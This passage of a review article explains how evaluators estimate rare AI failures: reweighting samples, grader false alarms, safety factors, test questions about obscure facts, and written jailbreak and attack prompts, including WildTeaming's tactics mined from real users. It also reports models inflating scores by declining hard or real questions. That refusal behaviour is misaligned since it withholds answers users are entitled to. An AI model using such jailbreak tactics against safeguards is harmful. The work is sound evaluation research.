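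The sum of these ratios, divided by the number of responses sampled, estimates how often the original model would respond harmfully. Suppose half of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the original model is on average 5,000 times less likely to write them than the unsafe version. The estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 responses to find one failure. If the two versions differ too much, a few responses with very large ratios can dominate the estimate. To prevent this, the unsafe version can write only the first few words and the original model can write the rest.

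Angell and colleagues tried the method on five openly available models with 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. Estimates from 1,000 reweighted responses generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and across all their experiments the team reports needing 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They excluded queries that produced no harmful response in 10,000 ordinary samples, so the comparison doesn't test the method's accuracy for rates much below 1 in 10,000. For some queries the method gives far lower estimates, including 5 in a trillion, which are too low to confirm by sampling.

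Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. At first, Llama responded harmfully to no more of the requests than Qwen2.5 7B did, but after about 1,000 samples per request it had responded harmfully to more. A safety ranking based on one answer per request may therefore not hold for a service that receives the same request thousands of times.

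Wording mattered even more. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated probability of a harmful response of about 1 in a million. One paraphrase raised it to 19%. An evaluator who tested only one wording could be off by a factor of roughly 200,000 about the risk when people phrase the question differently.

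The team then used all 7,725 paraphrases to test whether estimates from one set of queries could predict the risk from another. It randomly assigned 30% to an evaluation set and 70% to a "deployment" set. If a fraction F of evaluation queries have a harm probability no higher than some threshold, the predicted chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed that threshold is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions closely matched the results in the deployment set at several thresholds.

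This was easier than predicting real use, because both sets came from the same 309 requests and the same paraphrasing model. If the team split the paraphrases without regard to the request they came from, nearly every query in the deployment set had another version of the same request in the evaluation set. With 24 other versions of each request, the chance that none landed in the evaluation set is about 0.7²⁴, or 1 in 5,000. Keeping every version of some requests out of the evaluation set would have made the test harder, and comparing the predictions with messages from real users would have made it harder still. Angell and colleagues propose modelling ordinary users' queries as a next step.

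### False alarms from the grader

All these estimates depend on a grader, and small grading errors can swamp a rare failure. The rate at which a grader flags responses is

flagged rate = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true rate,

where the detection rate is the share of real failures that the grader catches. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relation to adjust the pass mark of a safety test, after estimating both of the grader's rates from a small set of human-labelled examples.

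Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations contains a real failure, and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations. In a million conversations, a grader that catches all ten failures also flags about 100 harmless conversations, so about ten of every eleven flags are wrong. An evaluator who counted every flag as a failure would overestimate the failure rate elevenfold.

In principle, evaluators can subtract the false alarms. Here, subtracting 10 false alarms from 11 flags per 100,000 leaves 1 real failure. But if the false-alarm rate is actually 9 per 100,000, the answer is 2, and if it is 11, the answer is zero. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10%, evaluators need around 100 false alarms, which takes about a million harmless conversations with reliable labels. Having people check the 110 flags is usually less work. This removes the false alarms but does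 not find failures that the grader missed.

A grader's clean record leaves its error rate uncertain. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a screening test for a disorder that affects about 1 newborn in 250,000. The test was negative for the first 13,000 babies, then positive for one author's child. If the test never gave false alarms, the child certainly had the disorder. If its false-alarm rate was at the rule-of-three limit of 3 in 13,000, the chance that the child had it was 1.7%. The authors combined the clean record with a prior judgement about how often such tests go wrong and estimated the chance at 5.3%, and the baby turned out to be healthy.

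MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had the same problem with AI graders. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's graders recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model did not confirm 94% of them. When the team checked one set of 4,002 flags, only 24 were real failures. In another incident, a supplier upgraded a grading model, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the graded products had not become less accurate.

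The team then narrowed its definitions to clear failures, chose a suitable model for each grader and, for many graders, required several runs to agree before raising a flag. After these changes, 43 of 88 flags were real. To check that the graders had not become too lenient, the team ran them on 570 invented severe failures, and they caught every one. One grader had only 12 such cases, the fewest of any, so the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate extends down to 73.5%. The invented failures were unambiguous by design, so they don't show how often the graders miss subtler ones.

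Missed failures also weaken the rule of three. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated agents that handle customers' transactions, found that one grader detected only about a fifth of the kinds of failure people had identified. If a grader catches one failure in five, 1,000 conversations without a flag put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.5% instead of 0.3%. If nobody has measured the detection rate, the absence of flags gives no upper limit.

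Stand-ins largely avoid the problem of false alarms because failures are common among them. In 1,000 stand-ins with a 20% failure rate, a grader with the same false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would correctly flag about 200 failures and probably raise no false alarms. The problem remains when evaluators search real traffic to estimate how often the situation occurs.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

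*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that run several AI agents together, advises multiplying the simulated failure rate by a *safety factor* to estimate the likely rate in deployment. The factor allows for the imperfect match between simulation and deployment. The guide recommends a smaller factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger one for a complex real-world setting. Evaluators still have to decide how much confidence corresponds to a factor of two, ten or a hundred.

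Multiplying a simulated failure rate by a factor doesn't work when the rate is very low or very high. If a simulation produces no failures, the result is zero whatever the factor, so evaluators would have to start from the rule-of-three limit instead. If the simulated rate is 20%, a factor of ten gives an impossible 200%.

A factor above one also assumes that failures are rarer in the simulation than in reality. Synthetic cases chosen for their difficulty tend to overstate the failure rate instead, and in the reweighting example the correct factor would be 0.1. Sometimes no single factor works. On the hard course in the driving experiments, for example, the simulator overstated failures for the camera system and understated them for the depth-sensor system.

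Evaluators could use past comparisons between simulated and real failure rates to justify the factor by which they multiply a new simulated rate. Suppose they have measured the ratio of the real rate to the simulated one in 19 earlier paired tests. If the new case is of the same kind, its ratio is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so there is a 1 in 20 chance that it will be the largest. Multiplying the new simulated rate by the largest earlier ratio would therefore give an estimate at least as high as the real rate 95% of the time. This calculation ignores sampling error in the rates, and it fails if the earlier tests covered common failures and the new case is a rare one.

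A company can collect such ratios by comparing its forecasts, including those from replayed traffic, with the failures that occur after release. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulation to an isolated test system, then to a limited pilot and finally to full deployment with monitoring. A pilot can provide ratios for fairly common failures but seldom for rare ones, because a small sample usually misses them.

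Safety factors can also mislead when evaluators combine them with other cautious figures. For example, an evaluator might multiply an upper limit on the situation frequency by an upper limit on the conditional failure rate, then apply a safety factor to the product. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% level implies. Cautious figures also distort comparisons between models. A model with no failures in 300 tests has an upper limit of 1%, and one with no failures in 3,000 has an upper limit of 0.1%, though the two may be equally safe.

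*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends that analysts use everything they know to form an estimate, rather than make it deliberately conservative, and carry its full uncertainty into the decision. They can then account separately for how bad each kind of error would be. Parulekar and Liu do this with a scoring rule that lets evaluators set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. In their experiments, the best estimation method depended on that setting. When underestimates were penalized heavily, a method that tended to overestimate could beat a less biased one.

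## Constructed questions about rarely mentioned facts

Language models often make false statements about obscure people, places and works, and Badhe and colleagues note that these statements tend to read as fluently as true ones. To measure how often models make them, evaluators need many questions about subjects that few texts mention, along with the correct answers. They can generate thousands of these question-answer pairs from a database of facts.

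### From a database entry to a graded answer

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used this method to make PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. They started with Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a *triple* of subject, relationship and object. For example, one triple lists Lazar Ristovski as the director of the film *The White Suit*. They wrote a question template for each of 16 relationships, and the one for directors produced "Who was the director of The White Suit?" They used the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how obscure it was. They counted a language model's response as correct if it contained any answer listed in Wikidata. OpenAI's GPT-3 incorrectly named Sachin Kundalkar as the director.

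Tests of this kind make up to three substitutions:

- Page views, or a count of links or database entries, replace the number of times the model met the fact in training.
- A template replaces a question that someone would really ask.
- In some tests, an invented name replaces an obscure real one.

### Early studies of obscurity and accuracy

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured exposure more directly, by counting the relevant documents in public training data. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence. The questions came from TriviaQA, which draws on trivia websites, and Natural Questions, which draws on people's Google searches. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), answered 25%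 of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The trend on Natural Questions was similar.

People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects are not simply harder. To test whether the documents cause the knowledge, Kandpal and colleagues trained one model on C4, a large collection of English web pages, and another on C4 after deleting every relevant document for a sample of TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions with few, so there was little accuracy to lose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that documents produce knowledge of common facts, but weaker evidence about rare ones.

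On PopQA, GPT-3 answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least popular subjects. A far smaller model, with about 6 billion parameters, answered about 15% of those 4,000 correctly. Greater size helped mostly on questions about well-known subjects.

For *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) built 18,171 questions from 423 templates, covering films, books, academic research and general knowledge. They ranked subjects by popularity and split them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The least popular group contains more than 99.9% of the films. They also told models to answer "unsure" when not confident, which separates false answers from admissions of ignorance.

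| Model and result | Well-known subjects | Middle group | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4, wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, correct | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, wrong | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |

Both models gave fewer correct answers about obscure subjects than about well-known ones. GPT-4 also gave fewer wrong answers about obscure subjects, because it declined to answer 65% of those questions. When it did answer, it was wrong 46% of the time, compared with 37% for well-known subjects.

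The overall score also depends on how many questions the designers take from each group. GPT-4 answered 59.3%, 55.0% and 10.9% of the film questions correctly in the three groups. If people asked about films in proportion to their popularity, a third of the questions would come from each group and the score would be about 42%. If people picked films at random from the database, it would be about 11%. Sun and colleagues note that the query logs of the major chatbots and search engines are not public, so outsiders don't know which mix is closer to real use.

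### Newer models, with and without search

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, tested 20 models without search in September and October 2026. They asked each model to list every fact it knew about 500 subjects, rather than answer specific questions. The subjects were chosen at random from Wikipedia, excluding very short or ambiguous entries. They compared the lists with each subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. These sources supported 84.4% of the statements from GPT-5.4, but its lists covered only 26.4% of the facts in the reference set. No model covered more than 35%. Several of these models now have stronger successors, so the exact figures may already be out of date.

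The early finding that performance improves only slowly with model size has held up. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose with the logarithm of its size. At that rate, BLOOM would need around a quadrillion parameters to reach a competitive score. Among the ten open models in *Beyond Questions*, a combined score for accuracy and coverage also rose with the logarithm of size, with a correlation of 0.81. However, Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored below a model with 12 billion.

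A model may omit a fact that it learned in training. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that the model is deliberately cautious about people, possibly because of safety training. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 17.2% of the reference facts at its lowest reasoning setting and 30.6% at its highest, mostly because it declined to answer less often.

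*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked for knowledge that models had but did not express. For questions that models had answered confidently but wrongly, it measured where the first word or word fragment of the correct answer ranked among the model's possible next ones. For common facts from TriviaQA, the typical rank was fifth or sixth. For obscure facts from PopQA, it was 16th in one small model and 42nd in another, and in the second model about 35% of correct answers fell outside the top 100. This suggests many errors about obscure facts come from missing knowledge, which different wording would not recover.

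A search tool can give a model facts it lacks if the search finds the right page. Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the best-matching Wikipedia passage for each PopQA question. This corrected 17% of its answers but made another 10% wrong, often because the passage was about a different subject with a similar name. In *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kumar, Kim and colleagues found that adding a passage from an automatic search reduced GPT-3's accuracy on the most obscure questions from 22.1% to 18.2%.

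*With Argus Eyes* (2026) concludes that adding search does not close the gap for obscure subjects, because search programs that compare texts by meaning also work less well on them. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one leading program's top ten passages contained the answer to 89.9% of PopQA questions about frequently mentioned subjects but only 55.0% of those about rare ones. They then trained an older program on about 22,000 constructed questions about obscure subjects, which raised its success rate on rare subjects from 52.3% to 74.5%. They made the training questions in much the same way as PopQA's, so part of the improvement may not carry over to questions that people write. The programs also searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, which is easier than searching the web for a subject with no Wikipedia page.

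### Page views as a measure of exposure

Page views are a reasonable but imperfect guide to what a model has learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.774 between page views and how well models recognised the facts in 78 test questions. The number of Wikipedia language editions linking to a subject had a correlation of 0.502 across a larger set, and did not improve the prediction once page views were known. This is probably because page views track how much people write about a subject in English, the main language of the training data.

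However, page views measure a subject's popularity, and a question concerns one fact about it. A famous museum may have a founding year that few texts mention. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that prominence greatly improved recognition of a subject's name but only slightly improved knowledge of its dates. Kandpal and colleagues found the same problem with counting the documents that mention a subject, whether or not they also mention the answer. That count predicted accuracy overall, but not for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, which are the questions a test of obscure facts is meant to cover.

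Results can depend on the measure of obscurity. Kumar and colleagues measured it by counting each subject's Wikidata triples. GPT-3 answered 26.5% of questions correctly for subjects with 15 to 100 triples and 22.1% for those with fewer than three, a much smaller gap than on PopQA. The number of triples may reflect how thoroughly volunteers have filled in an entry more than how often people write about the subject.

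Researchers can avoid these proxies when a developer publishes its training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted mentions of 25,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the data used to train OLMo, an open model. For models with secret training data, counts from a public collection may be an adequate substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents in five collections and found that the counts had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

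### Faulty questions and faulty grading

Automatically generated questions can have several valid answers because they leave out the identifying numbers that distinguish database entries with the same name. One PopQA question is about Michael Shelley's occupation, and its expected answer is "singer-songwriter". With search, GPT-3 answered that he was an applied mathematician, which is true of another Michael Shelley. Grading errors can also favour the model. When asked what country Pierre is in, GPT-3 was given a passage about a basketball player of that name and answered "the United States". The grader accepted this because the question was about Pierre, South Dakota.

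Some answers are easy to guess. Mallen and colleagues found no relationship between popularity and accuracy for questions about a subject's country, probably because a name often reveals the country. *Head-to-Tail* reduced ambiguity by adding details to its questions, such as a book's publication year. When asked who wrote the *Choke* published in 1996, GPT-4 still named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with that title, instead of Stuart Woods.

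Kumar and colleagues had GPT-3 write the questions from database triples, then checked by hand 100 answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong.

| Reason for the "wrong" mark | Share |
|---|---|
| The answer was false | 45% |
| The answer was more or less specific than expected | 19% |
| The question did not match the triple | 12% |
| The answer was right but worded differently | 9% |
| The question had several right answers | 3% |
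| Other, such as an ambiguous or useless triple | 12% |

These errors greatly lowered GPT-3's measured score, which was 22.1% on this set. Accepting the differently worded answers and the alternative right ones would raise it to about 31%. Also accepting answers at another level of detail, such as "South Korea" where the database has "Seoul", would raise it to about 46%.

Using a language model as the grader avoids many grading errors caused by differences in wording. In *Head-to-Tail*, ChatGPT's grades agreed with human judgement on 98% of 840 answers, but those were short answers with a known key. The grader in *Beyond Questions* had to decide whether web passages supported a statement, and it agreed with people 80% of the time. Checking statements against passages also counts a true statement against the model if the evaluators' sources don't mention it. That may happen more often for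 obscure subjects, which have fewer sources, and would make the effect of obscurity look larger than it is.

### Subjects that people really mention

Almost every question set described so far takes its subjects from an encyclopedia or a catalogue. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 7,917 names extracted from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They include a driving school, a podcast and a brand of beer. The researchers' web search found no Wikipedia page for 52% of the names, so a test built from Wikipedia would omit about half of these subjects.

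The team asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each subject, then used another model to check every claim against web pages. They compared subjects with and without a Wikipedia page for eight of the models. All eight, including two that could search the web, were less likely to write an error-free paragraph about a subject without a page. An error rate measured only on subjects with Wikipedia pages would therefore probably be too low for all the subjects these users mentioned.

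*WildHallucinations* takes only its subjects from real conversations and asks about each one in the same form: "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [entity]?" Real users may want something else, such as help with a driving school's website. Zhao and colleagues also removed ambiguous names and those for which they found no usable web pages, so the set excludes some of the most obscure subjects. When they checked a sample by hand, 19% to 27% of the claims marked as unsupported were not mistakes.

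The ranking of models depended on how the team treated refusals. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of supported claims, at 93.4% to GPT-4o's 92.3%, but it wrote about only 73% of the subjects. On the 5,891 subjects that all five leading models wrote about, GPT-4o came first, with 95.1% to Haiku's 93.7%. Haiku had raised its average by declining difficult subjects. Users may want a model to do this, but it is not evidence of greater knowledge.

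### Invented names in place of obscure ones

Evaluators don't need to find correct answers if they ask about things that don't exist, since any confident description must be false. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) created thousands of names for nonexistent things by recombining the names of real species and medicines, and by having language models invent businesses, events and products. They asked 13 models about these names, and also asked the same models about real facts from Wikipedia pages of varying prominence. The results for five of the models show how different the two tests are.

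| Model | Declined real questions | Answered real questions correctly | Treated invented names as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 32% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 40% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 53% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 17% | 86% |

Llama 3.1 8B ranked second of the 13 models on invented names but answered the fewest real questions correctly. It did well on invented names because it declined most questions of both kinds. Across the 13 models, success on invented names indicated a model's general caution but almost nothing about its knowledge. It had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how often a model declined real questions and only 0.05 with how many it answered correctly.

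Even as a measure of caution, the rate depends on how evaluators invent the names. GPT-4o treated 66% of the recombined species and medicines as real, but only 19% of the invented businesses, events and products. A recombined Latin name contains real parts that a model can use to write a plausible description. Refusals can also have unrelated causes. Google's Gemma models declined every question about invented medicines, but they also decline questions about real ones.

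Newer models still make this mistake. Giordano and Razniewski asked three models for facts about 100 nonexistent subjects and told them to return an empty list for anything unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of the subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. DeepSeek produced the most false statements, 1,944 compared with Llama's 617, so which of the two did worse depends on whether evaluators count subjects or statements.

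A model that can spot an invented name may still be wrong about a real subject that barely appears in its training data. If the data contains two sentences about a village, the model may recognise the name and make up the rest. Real subjects with no web presence are hard to include in either kind of test. Bang and colleagues took a lack of search results as a sign that a business did not exist, so a real shop that has never appeared online could be counted as invented. Zhao and colleagues dropped subjects without usable web pages.

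### Reasoning about obscure subjects

Many questions require a model to combine facts as well as recall them. For *CoLoTa*, Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) rewrote 3,300 questions and claims from two existing sets, replacing famous subjects with obscure ones. A question about whether François Mitterrand and Barack Obama had met while both were presidents became one about whether Liau Hiok-hian and Virginia Raggi could have met while both were council members. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, answered 88% of the original questions correctly and 67% of the rewritten ones. It still attempted 97% of the rewritten questions. Because the answers are either true or false, guessing would get about half right.

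The team also checked o1's explanations for the questions. The share of correct facts fell from 95% to 69%. The share of explanations with sound logic fell from 100% to 83%, a drop that a test of recall alone would not detect.

Obscurity may not account for the whole decline, because the team changed more than the names. It reworded questions to remove errors and made some harder by adding a step, such as identifying a city from a person born there. One edit changed the meaning of a claim, from "All nuns act in holy ways" to "Léocadie Gascoin considered her job to be holy". The original questions had also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. A cleaner experiment would change only the names and use new questions for both versions.

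### Comparing constructed questions with users' own

The popularity effect has the same direction in real questions. Kandpal and colleagues found it in Google searches as well as trivia questions, and Zhao and colleagues found it for subjects that chatbot users had mentioned. An evaluator can therefore expect a model to know less about a subject that few texts mention, whether the question comes from a template or a person.

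The evidence does not support using a score from constructed questions as the error rate on real ones. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that it is not firmly established how far their results apply to naturally occurring knowledge. One reason for doubt is wording. PopQA's results changed little when they tried different templates, but all of those templates asked for the same simple facts. Toroghi and colleagues cite work by Linjordet and Balog, who rewrote database questions in more natural language and found that systems built to answer from databases did worse on the rewritten questions.

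Rankings from constructed questions may not hold for real ones either, since even two constructed sets can rank the same programs differently. Zhang and colleagues tested five existing search programs on rare subjects from PopQA and from EntityQuestions, a similar set that uses Wikipedia links to measure popularity. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.3. BM25, an older program that matches words, was clearly the best on PopQA but third on EntityQuestions, where the programs' scores were close.

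None of these studies tested the same models on both template questions and users' own questions about the same obscure subjects, with one grading rule for both. Researchers could build such a test by selecting factual questions about rarely mentioned subjects from recorded conversations and writing a template version of each. The main difficulty would be establishing the correct answers, because many of these subjects have no database entry and someone would have to check the facts directly, for example by contacting a driving school.

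## Written attack prompts and the harmful requests people really make

Unlike constructed questions about obscure facts, attack prompts have no answer key, so evaluators must judge whether each response is harmful. Some are direct requests for something a model should refuse. Others are *jailbreaks*, which disguise the request or surround it with a story to get past the model's safety training. Both kinds stand in for messages from people who really want the answer, out of malice, curiosity or despair, and evaluators often have to imagine those messages.

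### From a list of harms to a test set

A synthetic test set usually starts with a list of harms. *The Safety Operator* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 200 harmful prompts, each with a harmless counterpart, in ten categories with fixed shares. Fraud and deception received 23% of the prompts, and self-harm received 3% (six prompts). Shares like these don't show how often people make each kind of request, and a harm that is not on the list gets no prompts.

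A person or a model then writes the requests. Those in *The Safety Operator* are direct commands of 12 to 14 words. *SSP-Bench* (2026) bases its subjects partly on reports of real AI incidents. But in one category, its designers told the model writing the requests to use one to three sentences and no role-play or hypothetical framing, because "Real users type concise requests, not essays." Such rules make a failure easier to interpret, but they also remove the backstory, hints and disguises that some real users add.

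In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied whether models would translate, summarise or otherwise process harmful text that a user pasted in. To produce this text, they had an "uncensored" model, which complies with any request, write 100 harmful questions in each of ten categories. They kept 50 per category and had the model write five passages in answer to each question, or 2,500 in all.

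Like test conversations built from one template, five passages on one question carry less information than five unrelated ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for this:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number of variants of each item, and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same item. With 25 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, a set of 520 prompts is worth about 153 independent ones.

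Filtering excludes more of the requests that real users make. Chu and colleagues discarded questions that were unrealistic or hard to understand, although real users do send confused messages. They then ran 2,500 passages through OpenAI's automatic moderation tool and removed the 1,143 it classified as not harmful. This removes harmless text, but also any harmful text the tool fails to detect. Finally, the team used the same tool to grade responses. Its grades matched human labels on about 81% of a sample of 600 responses.

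Kaur measured how narrow collections of written attack prompts can be by comparing two widely used ones, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of chatbot conversations. The attack prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But most of those queries were ordinary requests, which one would expect to differ from attack prompts. Kaur points out that the prompts could still be close to real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

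### Detectors that missed real users' messages

An early comparison with real harmful messages used toxicity detectors, programs that flag offensive or dangerous text. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people had sent over two weeks to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot. They judged 7.1% of the messages toxic, including 1.75% that were jailbreak attempts. They then tested existing detectors on the messages and trained one small language model on several older datasets and on half of the new one.

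| Detector | Toxic messages caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 11.7% | 84.3% |
| Google's Perspective | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% |
| Small model trained on machine-written toxic text (ToxiGen) | 61.3% | 20.4% |
| Small model trained on abuse of earlier chatbots (ConvAbuse) | 46.7% | 59.5% |
| Small model trained on ToxicChat | 68.7% | 75.9% |

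The detectors either missed most of the toxic messages or raised many false alarms. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a difference in style between social media, where people state their views directly, and chatbots, where people ask questions and give instructions, so a polite request can contain toxic content.

The setting of the older data mattered more than whether a person or a machine had written it, since much of it came from real people on social media and still transferred badly. The study is three years old, and it tested detectors, not the chatbots' own responses. It remains relevant to synthetic test sets because detectors often determine what goes into them. A filter that misses seven in eight toxic messages of the kind users send would also mistake similar prompts for harmless ones and remove them from a synthetic set.

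### Rewriting real posts

Chu and colleagues got a much better result when they checked whether using synthetic text had affected their findings. They had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and kept the 184 rewrites that OpenAI's moderation tool still labelled harmful. Nine models then performed the same nine tasks, such as translation and summarising, on the real posts and the rewrites.

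The score was the average number of tasks, out of nine, that led to a harmful response. GPT-5.2 scored 3.27 on the real posts and 3.20 on the rewrites, and Llama 3 scored 0.21 on both. No model's two scores differed by more than 0.1, and the nine models ranked in the same order on both versions. Chu and colleagues report no significant differences.

This is good evidence that machine phrasing alone does not change how models behave on average. But a rewrite takes from the real post almost everything that a generator would have to invent, including the subject, the target, the amount of detail and the writer's attitude. The mix of subjects also matches that of the real posts, because each post yields one rewrite. A model given only the word "harassment" has to supply all of this itself, and the 184 pairs do not test how realistically it does so.

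The selection of pairs also made agreement more likely. The moderation tool filtered both the original posts and the rewrites, so the comparison left out the 16 rewrites that the tool no longer rated as harmful. Averages can hide large differences on individual items, like those Angell and colleagues found between paraphrases of the same request.

The posts were real, but the researchers invented the requests to translate or summarise them. They warn that real requests may differ in tone, length, context and intent. A stricter test would generate prompts from a list of harms alone, collect real requests separately, and compare each model's failure rate on the two sets.

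### Borrowing tactics from real users

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a compromise in which the tricks come from real users and a model supplies the rest. The researchers began with messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They sent these to a model with light safety training and kept the nearly 17,000 that drew a harmful response. They read about 200 of those and identified 35 tactics, then used GPT-4 to search the rest for these tactics and new ones. This produced 105,438 examples of tactics in 5,688 groups, such as adding a content warning or presenting the request as humour.

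WildTeaming makes a new attack by giving a language model a plain harmful request and a few of these tactics, and having it rewrite the request to use them. Two filters discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9% of 159 requests from HarmBench, and PAIR, an established automatic method, succeeded on 78.6%. The difference was larger when the methods had to find several distinct attacks for the same request. Averaged over goals of one to five distinct attacks per request, the success rate was 60.1% for WildTeaming and 44.9% for PAIR.

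Real tactics therefore helped to find a wider range of failures, but neither success nor variety measures how closely the generated attacks resemble real ones. The model may combine tactics that no user would put together, and the underlying requests still come from a written list. The method also learned only from single-exchange conversations, so it could not learn how people gradually overcome a model's refusals over many messages. The researchers also discarded any real attack that failed against their lightly trained model, even if it would have worked against another.

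### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

The small share of chatbot users in danger of harming themselves is still a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, as the Australian Psychological Society noted. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

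Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested them on this subject with both written and real material. In December 2025, Anthropic published results for three kinds of test:

- Single messages written for the test. The results below are for those that show clear risk, such as a person in crisis asking about methods.
- Simulated conversations of several turns, which vary in severity and urgency.
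- Real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button. An older Claude model had written the earlier replies, and the new model continues from the middle.

| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single written messages | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Simulated conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continued real conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

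Length may explain part of the gap between the first two rows. If a model handles each message well 97.2% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get through ten messages without an error 75% of the time. In the longer test, the model also has to ask clarifying questions and offer help without being overbearing, and it can fail by refusing too much as well as by revealing too much.

The real conversations are also hard because they sometimes include bad replies from older models. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic says the test measures whether a model can recover from such a start, not how likely it is to respond well in a new conversation. The low scores therefore don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, even though the users were real.

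Measured progress also depends on the format. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the failure rate fell by half on single messages, by about two-thirds in simulated conversations and by 86% in continued real ones. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were nearly tied on single messages but 18 points apart on real conversations, so an evaluator who saw only the single-message results would have had no reason to prefer Opus. However, length, grading and earlier mistakes all vary between the formats, so the table can't isolate the effect of using synthetic messages. To isolate it, Anthropic would need synthetic conversations that match the real ones in length and in the kinds of earlier mistakes they contain.

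Results for newer models also depend on whether the test uses single requests or longer conversations. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to a high share of single harmful requests, but sometimes gave more detail than was desirable in longer conversations. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse than other recent models on single harmful requests, but about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns.

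The December tests left out the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives on Anthropic's own website. When Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, Anthropic largely corrected the problem by changing those instructions. A test without the system prompt may therefore overstate failures on the website, though it is closer to what happens when another company builds on the model without those instructions.

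*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared written tests with real use of Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for the company that makes Ash. They ran Ash on four published test sets, then examined 20,000 real conversations, and concluded that failure rates were far higher on the tests than in real use.

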